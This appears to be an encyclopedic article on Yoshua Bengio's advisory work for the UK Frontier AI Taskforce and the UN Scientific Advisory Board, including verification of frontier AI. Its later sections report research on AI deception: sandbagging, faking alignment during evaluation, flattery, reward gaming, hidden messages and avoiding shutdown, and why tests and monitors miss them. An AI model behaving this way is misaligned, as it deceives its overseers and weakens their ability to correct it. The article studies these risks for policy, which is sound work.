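# Yoshua Bengio's advisory roles with the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the United Nations

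## Why Bengio was asked for advice in 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. In August and September 2023 he joined two official advisory boards, one that advises the UN Secretary-General on all fields of science and one that advised the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team that studied the most advanced AI models. Earlier that year he had publicly changed his mind about the technology he helped to create, and he was now warning governments that it might cause a catastrophe.

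Bengio's field is deep learning, in which a network with many layers of simple connected units learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Today's chatbots and image generators all use it. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for this work. He was the most cited computer scientist in the world in 2022, according to the biography attached to *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee that July. He had also helped to draw up the Montreal Declaration, an early set of principles for responsible AI, and co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. In mid-2023, few scientists outside government had experience in both AI research and advisory work.

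### A change of mind in six months

Bengio knew the argument that AI could escape human control years before he took it to heart. He recalled in an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, followed the reasoning, and carried on with his research. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its failures. The next model, GPT-4, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought such systems lacked, and he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent two years on his own method for giving AI this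 ability, so he had reason to think that AI could soon acquire it.

Bengio's first public step was to sign an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. His reasons at the time mostly concerned what people might do with AI: propaganda, careless companies, and power concentrated in a few hands. He mentioned systems that act against their makers' goals, but wrote that harm to people alive today was much more tangible than long-term risk. He had only slim hope that the companies would slow down.

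By May the emphasis had shifted to the danger of rogue AI, which Bengio set out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible. A computer with human-level learning ability would probably overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read the whole internet. Engineers already knew how to train systems that pursue goals. He concluded that someone could build a superintelligent system with goals of its own, and that it might do enormous harm unless those goals firmly included human well-being. Bengio granted the objection that this was possible but far from certain. He answered that nobody yet knew how to align such a system reliably with human values, and that a single malicious or careless builder would be enough to cause the harm. His reply supports caution but does not give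 a probability, and he did not claim that it did.

At the end of May, Bengio and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement with the heads of AI companies that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who worked for Meta, publicly disagreed, as Bengio noted in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). But in his Senate testimony, Bengio listed LeCun among those who now expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. If that is accurate, the two men disagreed more about how dangerous such machines would be than about when they would arrive.

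In June 2023, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* cut his estimate for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, which he called a 95% confidence interval. In August he gave the same range for human-level AI with 90% confidence. These are one expert's judgements, and the changes in percentage and wording suggest that he held them loosely. But his underlying worry has lasted, and *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, December 2025) still named loss of control as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk, along with destruction by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones.

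### What he asked governments to do

Bengio set out his requests most fully to the US Senate on 25 July 2023, before either board had been announced. He mainly asked for money for safety research, public oversight of powerful models, and agreement between countries.

In testimony published as the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Bengio asked for at least as much spending on safety as the world devotes to making AI more capable. This was a very large request, since Russell, who testified beside him, put private investment in the most ambitious AI companies at roughly $10 billion a month. Bengio wanted research on safety methods and governance to be open to everyone, but research on defences against hostile AI to be secret. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he proposed that a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies do the secret work, with public money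 but independent of any one government. If one of those countries stopped being a democracy, he argued, the others would still hold AI of comparable power.

Bengio's second request was for the industry to be more open to public scrutiny. He wanted licences for developers of highly capable systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and independent audits. Developers would have to document their safety analysis before training, before release and after release. He also told the senators that the seven companies that had just made voluntary safety promises at the White House probably had different ideas of what a dangerous system was, and that government should write the definition. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford discuss the urgent need to regulate AI*, he suggested at a public discussion that governments build "something like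 a CERN of AI", a reference to the physics laboratory that European states run together, so that companies would not own all future progress.

Bengio admitted that licences that keep dangerous systems away from most people also give power to the few licence holders. To address this, he proposed requiring a good share of the licensed organisations to work for public goals.

Internationally, Bengio wanted a treaty and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US federal advisory committee that the first step was to talk to China and agree on principles for monitoring AI risk, and then to bring in the G7, the UN and countries with no advanced AI of their own. He thought safety rules should apply to every country, while the secret defensive work should be kept among allies.

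In his testimony, Bengio called the UK's AI taskforce a good example of how to begin, some weeks before he joined its board. The praise makes him a sympathetic choice, but it does not explain why the British government chose him. Asked about countermeasures, he also said that by his calculations the right regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He gave no working, so a minister who heard the figure could not have checked it.

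### What a scientific assessment of risk involves

Bengio acknowledged this weakness in the August post. He wrote that nobody has statistics on machines more capable than people, and that AI researchers cannot settle the matter with the controlled experiments they are used to. He said scientists should not claim more than the evidence supports, but people with decisions to make have to take precautions before the evidence is complete.

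In the June FAQ he had tried to make the disagreement at least tractable, by breaking one huge question into four smaller ones. Suppose there is no significant new regulation. What is the probability (A) that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford? If they do, how likely is it (B) that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, or (C) that someone instructs it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned? And if either happens, how likely is it (D) that existing defences protect us? Bengio combined the answers like this:

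risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. Someone who answers one half to every question gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. Someone who gives the same first three answers but thinks the defences have a 95% chance of holding gets about 2%. The formula doesn't settle which of them is right, but it shows that they disagree about the defences. Bengio suggested polling experts from several fields, calculating the product for each expert's answers, and averaging the results.

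A government that wants more than a poll needs three kinds of work, and they are easy to confuse.

An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to find dangerous abilities or behaviour. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described one at the same Senate hearing. Over six months, his company and outside biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help with the steps in making a biological weapon that textbooks and Google do not cover. It could fill in some of them, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei predicted that models might supply all the missing steps within two or three years. That prediction extrapolates from the test and deserves less confidence than the test itself. He also acknowledged that a test can seem reliable and later prove not to be. In the revised version of *AI Scientists*, a blog post on safer designs, Bengio calls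 such tests "spot checks" because testers can ask a model only a limited number of questions and cannot be certain how it would answer others.

Evidence synthesis is a structured review of existing research that sets out what is known, what experts dispute and how sure they are. The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the policy institute IISD cites as a body that puts science at the service of policymakers. Its authors read published studies and report to governments on where the studies agree, rather than running climate experiments of their own. A synthesis on AI would have to present a dispute like the one between Bengio and LeCun fairly and show how far the evidence settles it.

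Verification is a way for one party to confirm another's claims about how an AI system was built, tested or used. For example, if a company announces that it tested a new model for help with weapons and found no danger, an outside auditor can verify that claim by reading the test records and repeating some of the tests. Russell told the senators that accountants audit company results because the stock market would collapse if firms could make up their quarterly figures. He was talking about disinformation, but the comparison fits AI developers at least as well. Bengio's demand for documentation at every stage supported verification, because auditors need records to check.

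Any of the three can fail while the others succeed. For example, an honest company can run a poor test, and a careful review can rely on results that no outsider has confirmed.

### What an advisory seat does and does not confer

Members of an advisory board are heard by the officials they advise. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in the InterAcademy Partnership's *United Nations Establishes Scientific Advisory Board* that his board would advise him and his senior management team. The UN Scientific Advisory Board (2025) later planned its year around science briefs, briefings for UN officials and public communication. An adviser may also gain a louder public voice. Bengio wrote in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* that he wanted to use his public voice and expertise to reduce the risks from AI.

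An adviser has no vote on policy, no budget and no regulatory power. He cannot make a company hand over a model for testing, and officials are free to ignore his advice. By contrast, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, wanted a new US regulator with real enforcement power and resources, and cared little what it was called, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Most of what Bengio had asked for, including licences, bans and a treaty, required a regulator of that kind or a negotiation between states, so neither of the boards he joined could grant it.

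This also makes an adviser's influence hard to trace. Bengio, Amodei and Russell all backed outside testing of AI models at the same hearing, so when a government later took up the idea, it was following advice from several people.

### The bodies by date

The names are similar enough to cause trouble, above all at the UN.

- August 2023: Guterres announced the Scientific Advisory Board on the 3rd, in the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board for Independent Advice* (2023). It covers all of science, and Bengio is a member.
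- September 2023: Bengio joined the advisory board of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had until then been the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- October 2023: Guterres launched a separate AI Advisory Body, on how the world should govern AI. It had 39 members and was to consult the Scientific Advisory Board, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*.
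- November 2023: Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the review that became the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. The UK AI Safety Institute succeeded the Taskforce the same month.
- 2025 to 2026: The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and appointed its 40 experts. This panel deals only with AI and is distinct from both of the UN bodies of 2023.

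## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and its advisory board

In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that would study the general-purpose AI models behind services such as ChatGPT. On 18 June it named as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of the field since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled the team on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, and could make decisions quickly. He had investments in the industry and agreed to measures that included selling his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

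The Taskforce's three jobs were safety research, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's own capabilities. Safety research came first, and on 7 September the government changed the name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" meant general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the abilities of the most advanced models then available. That day the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) released its first progress report, in which Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for such models, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

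The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, made the case more fully in a November letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). She wrote that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that governments could not make good policy for a technology they did not understand. She added that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge and could expose a private company to legal trouble. That last claim is too strong, because Anthropic had already spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts, as its chief executive told the US Senate in July. But a government can check a model's answers against secret knowledge that a company does not have.

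### The seven advisers

Hogarth announced an advisory board along with the new name. It had seven initial members:

- Yoshua Bengio.
- Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models.
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security.
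- Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners.
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, who was also the Prime Minister's representative for that autumn's AI safety summit.

Hogarth explained the mix by saying that several of the risks from frontier AI involve national security. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps real attackers find hard. Intelligence agencies know more about that than computer scientists, who know more about how a test of a model can mislead. Stokes-Lampard was there to represent people who would encounter AI in their daily work, such as doctors making diagnoses.

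Four of the board's seven members already held government posts, although official texts sometimes call it "external". Its two AI researchers both took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and no member was an obvious advocate of LeCun's view that such fears are misplaced.

Ministers described the board's duties only in general terms. BusinessCloud reported that members would give evidence-based advice in their own fields. That month, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose (2023), said in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* that the board would help guide the Taskforce's safety research before the summit.

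In his statement on joining, Bengio repeated the complaint he had made in Washington that the world had invested heavily in making AI more capable but "not nearly enough" in protecting the public, either through safety research or governance. He also credited the UK with "greatly needed leadership" in bringing countries together on AI risk. He did not say what he expected to do on the board. McGrath (2023), in *Turing Prize laureate and GCHQ boss join Sunak’s AI taskforce*, reported the first part of the statement, along with the department's assurance that it had chosen members after "robust due diligence".

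### From one researcher to Bletchley Park

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years of experience. Hogarth measured progress by the combined experience of his research team, which passed 50 years in 11 weeks. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 years in its second progress report, on 30 October. This measure is odd because a few senior recruits can raise it a lot, and it does not reflect what they have found out. Hogarth later switched to a simple headcount. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers that February, and there were more than 30 by May.

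The recruits were still an achievement for a government department. Hogarth called hiring the hardest part of the job because he could not match what AI companies paid. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director and kept his university post. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, joined in October.

By the end of October, the Taskforce also had 11 outside partner organisations. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits worked on cyberattacks, and Apollo Research on models that might deceive the people overseeing them. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to design tests of AI's effects on society. ARC Evals had grown out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, so at least one adviser had close ties to a partner. According to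 the first progress report, the department's usual conflict-of-interest policy covered all appointments.

Access to the companies' models took longer. In June the government announced that AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access". By September, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to "deep" access. But on 30 October, two days before the summit, Hogarth wrote that his team was still working with the companies to secure it. The Taskforce had no legal power to demand a model, so it still depended on the companies to provide their models for independent evaluation.

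Sunak's AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the first day on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth predicted that they would be the most compelling and nuanced presentation of these risks any government had given. He said he hoped to raise awareness, and a ten-minute demonstration is better suited to that than to measuring a risk.

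The summit produced more lasting commitments. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety tests. Governments also commissioned the scientific review that Bengio later chaired. In a comment that Mila published, he said he was encouraged by how seriously governments, companies and civil society groups had taken the issues.

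### What Bengio reviewed

*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the summit, provides the firmest evidence of Bengio's work for the British government that autumn. Its acknowledgements thank eight expert reviewers: Bengio, Christiano, Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. The paper adds that it does not represent the reviewers' views and that they "only provided comments for consideration". Six of the eight were not among the board's initial members, so this was a separate panel, and the paper does not show that the board itself did anything. The panel was also broader than the board and included Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

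The paper criticised safety testing as "ad-hoc", with no established standards or scientific grounding. It described two ways to check a model, both with serious limits. Researchers can try to understand the model's inner workings, but by late 2023 they had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models much smaller than those in use. They can also give the model inputs and observe what it does, but these tests are only spot checks, a term Bengio also uses.

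Timing was a further problem, because developers can cheaply make a model more capable after a test by giving it better prompts, tools such as a web browser, or software that lets it plan and act in steps. A model that shows no sign of a dangerous ability in March may show it in June without any new training. The paper also found little capacity in government for outside checks. These problems made things harder for a Taskforce set up to run evaluations, but they were also the best argument for funding one.

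The paper distinguishes two routes to loss of control. In the first, people hand over control gradually. Organisations give AI systems increasingly important decisions because the systems are cheaper than human decision-makers or do better work, and users trust them too much. In time the economy depends on these systems and taking control back becomes costly, even though no developer planned it.

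On the second route, AI systems act to increase their own influence. The paper argued that this would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed when people resist. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended. The paper reported early signs of skills such as manipulation and hacking in 2023 models, but no system that could survive and copy itself on the internet without help. It called the whole danger "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and noted that many experts thought it very unlikely.

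Parts of this resemble Bengio's writing. His June FAQ had also distinguished people who give an AI a catastrophic goal from people who make one dangerous by mistake. But the distinction was common among safety researchers, and Christiano, whose speciality was AI alignment, read the same draft. On other points, the paper is far from Bengio's views. He expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, while the paper said that many researchers, and perhaps most, did not expect it within 20 years. The paper also named loss of public trust in AI as the overarching risk, because it could deny people the technology's benefits, whereas Bengio's overriding fear was catastrophe. Without the reviewers' comments, which do not appear to be public, outsiders cannot tell which sentences he changed, if any.

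### The board that closed the same week

The government closed another advisory board on 9 September 2023, two days after the Taskforce named Bengio and its other advisers. The eight-member board advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit in the same department as the Taskforce that worked on how organisations use data and AI. It had met for the last time on 5 September.

The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported the closure, which ministers had not announced publicly. Critics told the outlet that Sunak had adopted technology entrepreneurs' dramatic fears and neglected AI already used in Britain, for instance to predict welfare fraud. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, called the focus on human-level AI "a misleading framing", because even someone who accepted the idea would still have to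 decide what to regulate now.

The department replied that members had served fixed terms and that it now consulted a broader group of experts, including former members, without a formal board. Camrose told the House of Lords the same in October. "Sacks" is a strong word because the terms ended in September, but ministers could have appointed successors and chose not to.

The minutes of the last meeting support some of the criticism. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) recorded that members found the term "AI safety" ambiguous. Staff answered that, for the Taskforce and the summit, it meant long-term risks from frontier AI. Members warned a visiting minister that this framing could be divisive. They also worried that the rush of work for the summit and the Taskforce would take staff away from an algorithmic transparency project, which asks public bodies to disclose the algorithms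 they use to make decisions about people.

The charge of neglect is only partly fair to the Taskforce. One of its four summit demonstrations dealt with harm to society, and the October paper had sections on bias and jobs. By the end of October, Rumman Chowdhury, a member of the closed board, was working with the Taskforce on the social effects of AI. But all of this concerned frontier models. The Taskforce's work did not cover the kind of tool the closed board had followed most closely, such as older, simpler algorithms that flag benefit claims as suspicious.

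The disbanded board also appears to have been more open than the Taskforce's. A former member told The Record that it "kept minutes and was transparent", and it had a public register of members' interests. For the Taskforce's board, no terms of reference, minutes or meeting dates appear to be public. In October 2023 an MP asked for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and of the AI Council, another advisory group the department had just disbanded. The reply from the minister Paul Scully, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), described the council's terms but gave none for the Taskforce. Some secrecy was to be expected because the director of GCHQ sat on the board, but publishing the meeting dates would probably do little harm.

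### From Taskforce to institute

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth stayed as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that the Taskforce's advisory board would advise the institute. Donelan's letter of the same day did not mention the board but stated that AISI would not be a regulator.

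The evaluation work has grown considerably since then. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download with those of the leading closed models. It found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Access has improved too. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been among a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. But the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model, the same weakness as in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point this out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, while crediting the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale.

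The board's later history is harder to trace. In May 2024 Hogarth thanked its members for their support over the past year, naming Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins. He left out Christiano, who had become head of AI safety at the equivalent US institute that spring, though Hogarth indicated that his list was incomplete. An earlier version of the AI Security Institute's "About" page, still online in June 2026, described an advisory board of national security and machine learning leaders "such as Yoshua Bengio". The institute therefore still claimed him as an adviser, but the page doesn't show that he was giving any advice.

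By November 2026 the line had been removed from the page. AISI had changed its leadership in the meantime, and Leung had become vice-chair in September. Neither the government nor Bengio appears to have announced that the board has closed or that he has left it. The board may have closed without an announcement, or someone may simply have rewritten the page.

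## The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board

On 3 August 2023, five weeks before his UK appointment, António Guterres named Bengio to his new Scientific Advisory Board. Its members advise UN leaders on climate, biology and medicine as well as AI, a far wider scope than the UK board had. The UN board has published much of its advice, including a short brief on how to check AI developers' claims and another on AI systems that mislead people.

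### Members and procedure

Guterres gave seven of the 14 seats to outside scholars. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio appointed Member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), Bengio and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford were the two computer scientists among them. The others were the ecologist Sandra Díaz, the climate researcher Saleemul Huq, the Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof, the law professor Thuli Madonsela, and Alan Lightman, who teaches humanities at MIT. The remaining seats went to the chief scientists of five UN agencies, to Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, and to Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University.

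In his statement on joining, Bengio praised UN leaders' "unwavering dedication" to the scientific method and said he looked forward to helping Guterres in "raising the voice for science-based policy and decision-making". He did not mention AI, the subject of his testimony in Washington nine days earlier.

By February 2025, Asha de Vos, who runs a marine research organisation, had replaced Huq on the Board's membership list. HEJNU's *African scientific leadership gains global voice* reported that the malaria researcher Abdoulaye Djimdé has also joined. Eleven scientific organisations support the members, including the International Science Council and Southern Voice, a network of think tanks in developing countries. These organisations join working groups, look out for new developments and circulate the Board's reports, according to UNU's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board*.

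According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications*, members set the priorities for briefs with advice from the Secretary-General, and UN leaders can also request a subject. UNU staff then review the research and write a draft, and outside specialists discuss the subject at a roundtable, so a Board member is not necessarily the author of its briefs. The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme supports this work, and its managers listed getting the members together regularly as one of their main difficulties in the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026).

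AI is a small part of the Board's output. By late August 2026 the website of the Social Science Research Council listed twelve of the Board's briefs, on subjects including deep-sea mining, small nuclear reactors and climate tipping points, and two of them concerned AI. AI is more prominent in the Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), a review of likely developments that draws on 192 scientists and technologists. But a dedicated briefing that the Board's staff prepared for Guterres in 2025 covered neurotechnology and synthetic biology.

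### Checking claims about frontier AI

Governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and they cannot easily confirm what their rivals are building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief of 13 June 2025, assesses ways to check. The Board argued that trusted verification could lower the risk of an arms race and make it easier to share the technology. The brief's definition of frontier AI comes from the British discussion paper that Bengio reviewed in 2023.

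The Board judged that inspectors could not yet rely on methods for examining a model's inner workings, and that even developers struggle to confirm many properties of their own models. Facts about how a company built a model are easier to check. They include how much compute it used, where the chips are, where the training data came from and whether staff ran the safety tests they had promised. The Board described four ways to check such facts:

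- **Audits by people.** Inspectors visit, read records and ask questions, which requires some access and some trust.
- **Software.** The developer keeps records that are hard to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography. For example, it could give an outsider a short digital fingerprint of each day's log. If someone edits the log later, the fingerprint no longer matches.
- **Hardware.** The chips, or devices attached to them, provide evidence of what the machines did.
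- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Employees can contradict a false claim by their employer without losing their jobs.

The Board called compute one of the most promising things to check, and gave five reasons:

- **It is necessary.** The compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which multiplies to about a millionfold.
- **It is detectable.** Large data centres are hard to hide, while data and algorithms fit on a disk.
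- **It is excludable.** A supplier can withhold chips, but cannot take back an algorithm that others have copied.
- **It is quantifiable.** Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between machines.
- **It is concentrated.** One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a system would need the consent of relatively few firms.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted that the power to withhold chips also makes the idea contentious, because some countries already restrict chip exports. A government subject to those controls may well see verification as another way to keep it behind. Better algorithms could also let a company train a dangerous model on far fewer chips, and inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would miss it.

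### One training run, step by step

The Board's most concrete idea was a reporting scheme with cloud companies, which rent out computing power, as gatekeepers. It would begin with very large training runs only, and a note gives 10²⁶ operations as an example of the threshold. Suppose a company rents 25,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. It would reach the threshold in about 116 days, and the scheme would work like this:

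1. Before training starts, the company notifies its government or an agreed international body.
2. It asks a cloud provider for the 25,000 chips.
3. The provider confirms the notification, and only then gives the company access.
4. The authorities now know who is training the model and where.

In a stricter version, governments would license developers, and providers would turn away anyone without a licence. The Board compared the providers' role to that of airlines, which check passenger lists, and banks, which check customers' identities.

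The scheme would make it harder to train a frontier model in secret on rented chips, at least in the countries that joined. But officials still could not tell from the notification whether the finished model is dangerous. There is also no independent gatekeeper when a company trains on its own chips, as several of the largest developers do. The Board judged the scheme technically feasible and left others to assess the politics, which is probably the harder part.

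### Devices that rivals might trust

Governments that would never admit each other's auditors might accept checks run by a computer instead. Recent chips offer confidential computing, which keeps a calculation private even from the people who run it. A developer supplies a secret model, a tester supplies secret questions, and both inspect the code that combines them. Each learns only the result. This could suit a body like AISI, whose tests draw on classified knowledge. But the Board doubted that the protection would hold against every state.

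Inspectors could also fit existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and with monitors on the connections between chips. These would record energy use and communication but reveal nothing about the calculation. Designers could also build a verification mechanism into new chips, which could in principle confirm any property of a computation, or even enforce a rule, without exposing secrets. Rival states could also build and guard a neutral data centre together.

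Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks between states can work. Among those the Board consulted or read, optimists estimated that the checks would cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought they were impossible. The Board did not explain who held which view, but one likely reason they disagree is that they have different opponents in mind. A device that stops a company from cheating may not stop an intelligence service that controls the building and has years to study the chip. The Board expected sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years and suggested starting with cryptographic records or self-reporting.

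### Who wrote the verification brief

A week after the brief was published, Kgomo (2025) named Bengio, Gill and Marwala as its authors, along with unnamed university collaborators, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a post to an AI safety mailing list. The brief lists no authors. A note at the end attributes its views to the Board's independent scientists, a group that includes Bengio but not Gill or Marwala, who are UN officials.

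The same note acknowledges two reviewers, David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, and 15 participants in an expert roundtable. The participants included Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Bengio in 2023, and Robert Trager, who had co-written a paper, cited in the brief, on cloud providers as gatekeepers. Another note credits the licensing and reporting recommendation to an AI initiative at the Oxford Martin School.

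Bengio had asked the US Senate for a register of models trained above a compute threshold, so the scheme fits his views. But according to the notes, it came from other people, and he may only have approved it.

### AI systems that mislead

In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board published *AI Deception*, which defines deception as an AI system misleading people or other systems about what it knows, intends or can do. Under this definition, a chatbot that has the right answer but agrees with the user's wrong one is being deceptive, while one that invents a court case because it has no better guess is making an ordinary mistake. The Board reported that widely used systems already show deceptive behaviour.

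It is less clear whether deception requires intent. The summary on the SSRC's site describes behaviour that "intentionally" shapes beliefs, but the Board's own March summary does not include that word. Researchers can test whether a system gives people a false impression much more easily than they can establish its intent. But ordinary mistakes also give false impressions, so a definition without intent needs another way to distinguish deception from mistakes, such as evidence that the system had the correct information.

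Southern Voice's *Unpacking AI Deception and Its Implications for the Global South* (2026), an opinion article about the brief, sets out its three categories:

- **Behaviour signalling** is about what a system shows to others. It may flatter users, bluff, hide an ability during a test, or appear to share its developers' aims only while they are evaluating it.
- **Internal process deception** is about how a system reaches its result. It may earn a high score without doing the intended task, give an explanation that does not match its real reasoning, or hide information inside ordinary text.
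- **Goal-environment deception** is about a system's aims and surroundings, and includes manipulating the setting in which it works.

The categories closely match those in Chen and colleagues' *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey on the brief's reading list.

The brief gives four causes. Developers may reward the wrong thing. If people rate pleasing answers highly, for example, training favours flattery over accuracy. An AI system can also gain an advantage by misleading others when several systems compete or negotiate. A system trained to reach a goal may do better at it if nobody corrects it or shuts it down. Finally, systems learn from human writing, which contains plenty of deceit.

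### Why deception undermines testing

Deception adds to the weakness Bengio had pointed out when he called safety tests spot checks. Adding test questions doesn't help much if a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the agreed evaluation and reported the score honestly, but the score could still misrepresent how the model behaves. Compute reporting avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's answers, but it provides no information about how the model behaves.

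The Board considered three ways to detect deception and found none sufficient alone. Text analysis searches a system's writing for signs of deception, including its stated reasoning, which may not be its real reasoning. Black-box testing compares a system's behaviour in different situations without looking inside it, so it covers only the situations tested. Internal inspection avoids both problems in principle, but nine months earlier the Board had called such methods inadequate for verification.

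Developers can also try to prevent deception by improving rewards, training systems to be more truthful, or limiting what systems can do and access without human approval. The Board warned that systems may adapt to these measures. Chen and colleagues compare countermeasures to natural selection, because training away detectable deception lets undetectable kinds survive. That is a good reason to keep some detection methods out of training, so that systems do not learn to defeat them.

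The Board asked governments to cooperate more closely, agree on shared evaluation standards and act before more capable forms of deception become common in widely used products. It argued that regulation, monitoring and safer design must advance together. As UNU summarizes them, these requests are all less concrete than the 2025 reporting scheme, and governments could endorse them without changing any laws.

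### Bengio's work on the reading list and in the podcast

Bengio is the lead author of two of the seven works on the deception brief's reading list: the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and a paper on whether a "scientist AI" could be safer than AI agents that act on their own. The Board's warning that deception could lead to loss of control also matches his main concern. These links connect him to the brief more closely than anything in the verification notes does, but they don't show that he wrote any of it.

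In May 2026 Bengio and the AI policy expert Charlotte Stix were guests on the first episode of *Science Forward*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's podcast. The 15-minute episode, "When AI Learns to Lie", covered whether AI can manipulate people, who should set the rules for powerful systems and whether governments are keeping up. According to the Board's announcement, Bengio also explained why he dislikes being called the "Godfather of AI" and talked about the AI tools he uses, and the episode included a case for international cooperation. The publicity does not give his answers in detail.

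According to UNRIC's *Science Forward*, Südhof discussed mirror life, the subject of another recent brief, in the second episode. Members apparently help present the briefs closest to their own fields. The podcast is probably the clearest public record of something Bengio personally did for the Board.

### Who has used the briefs

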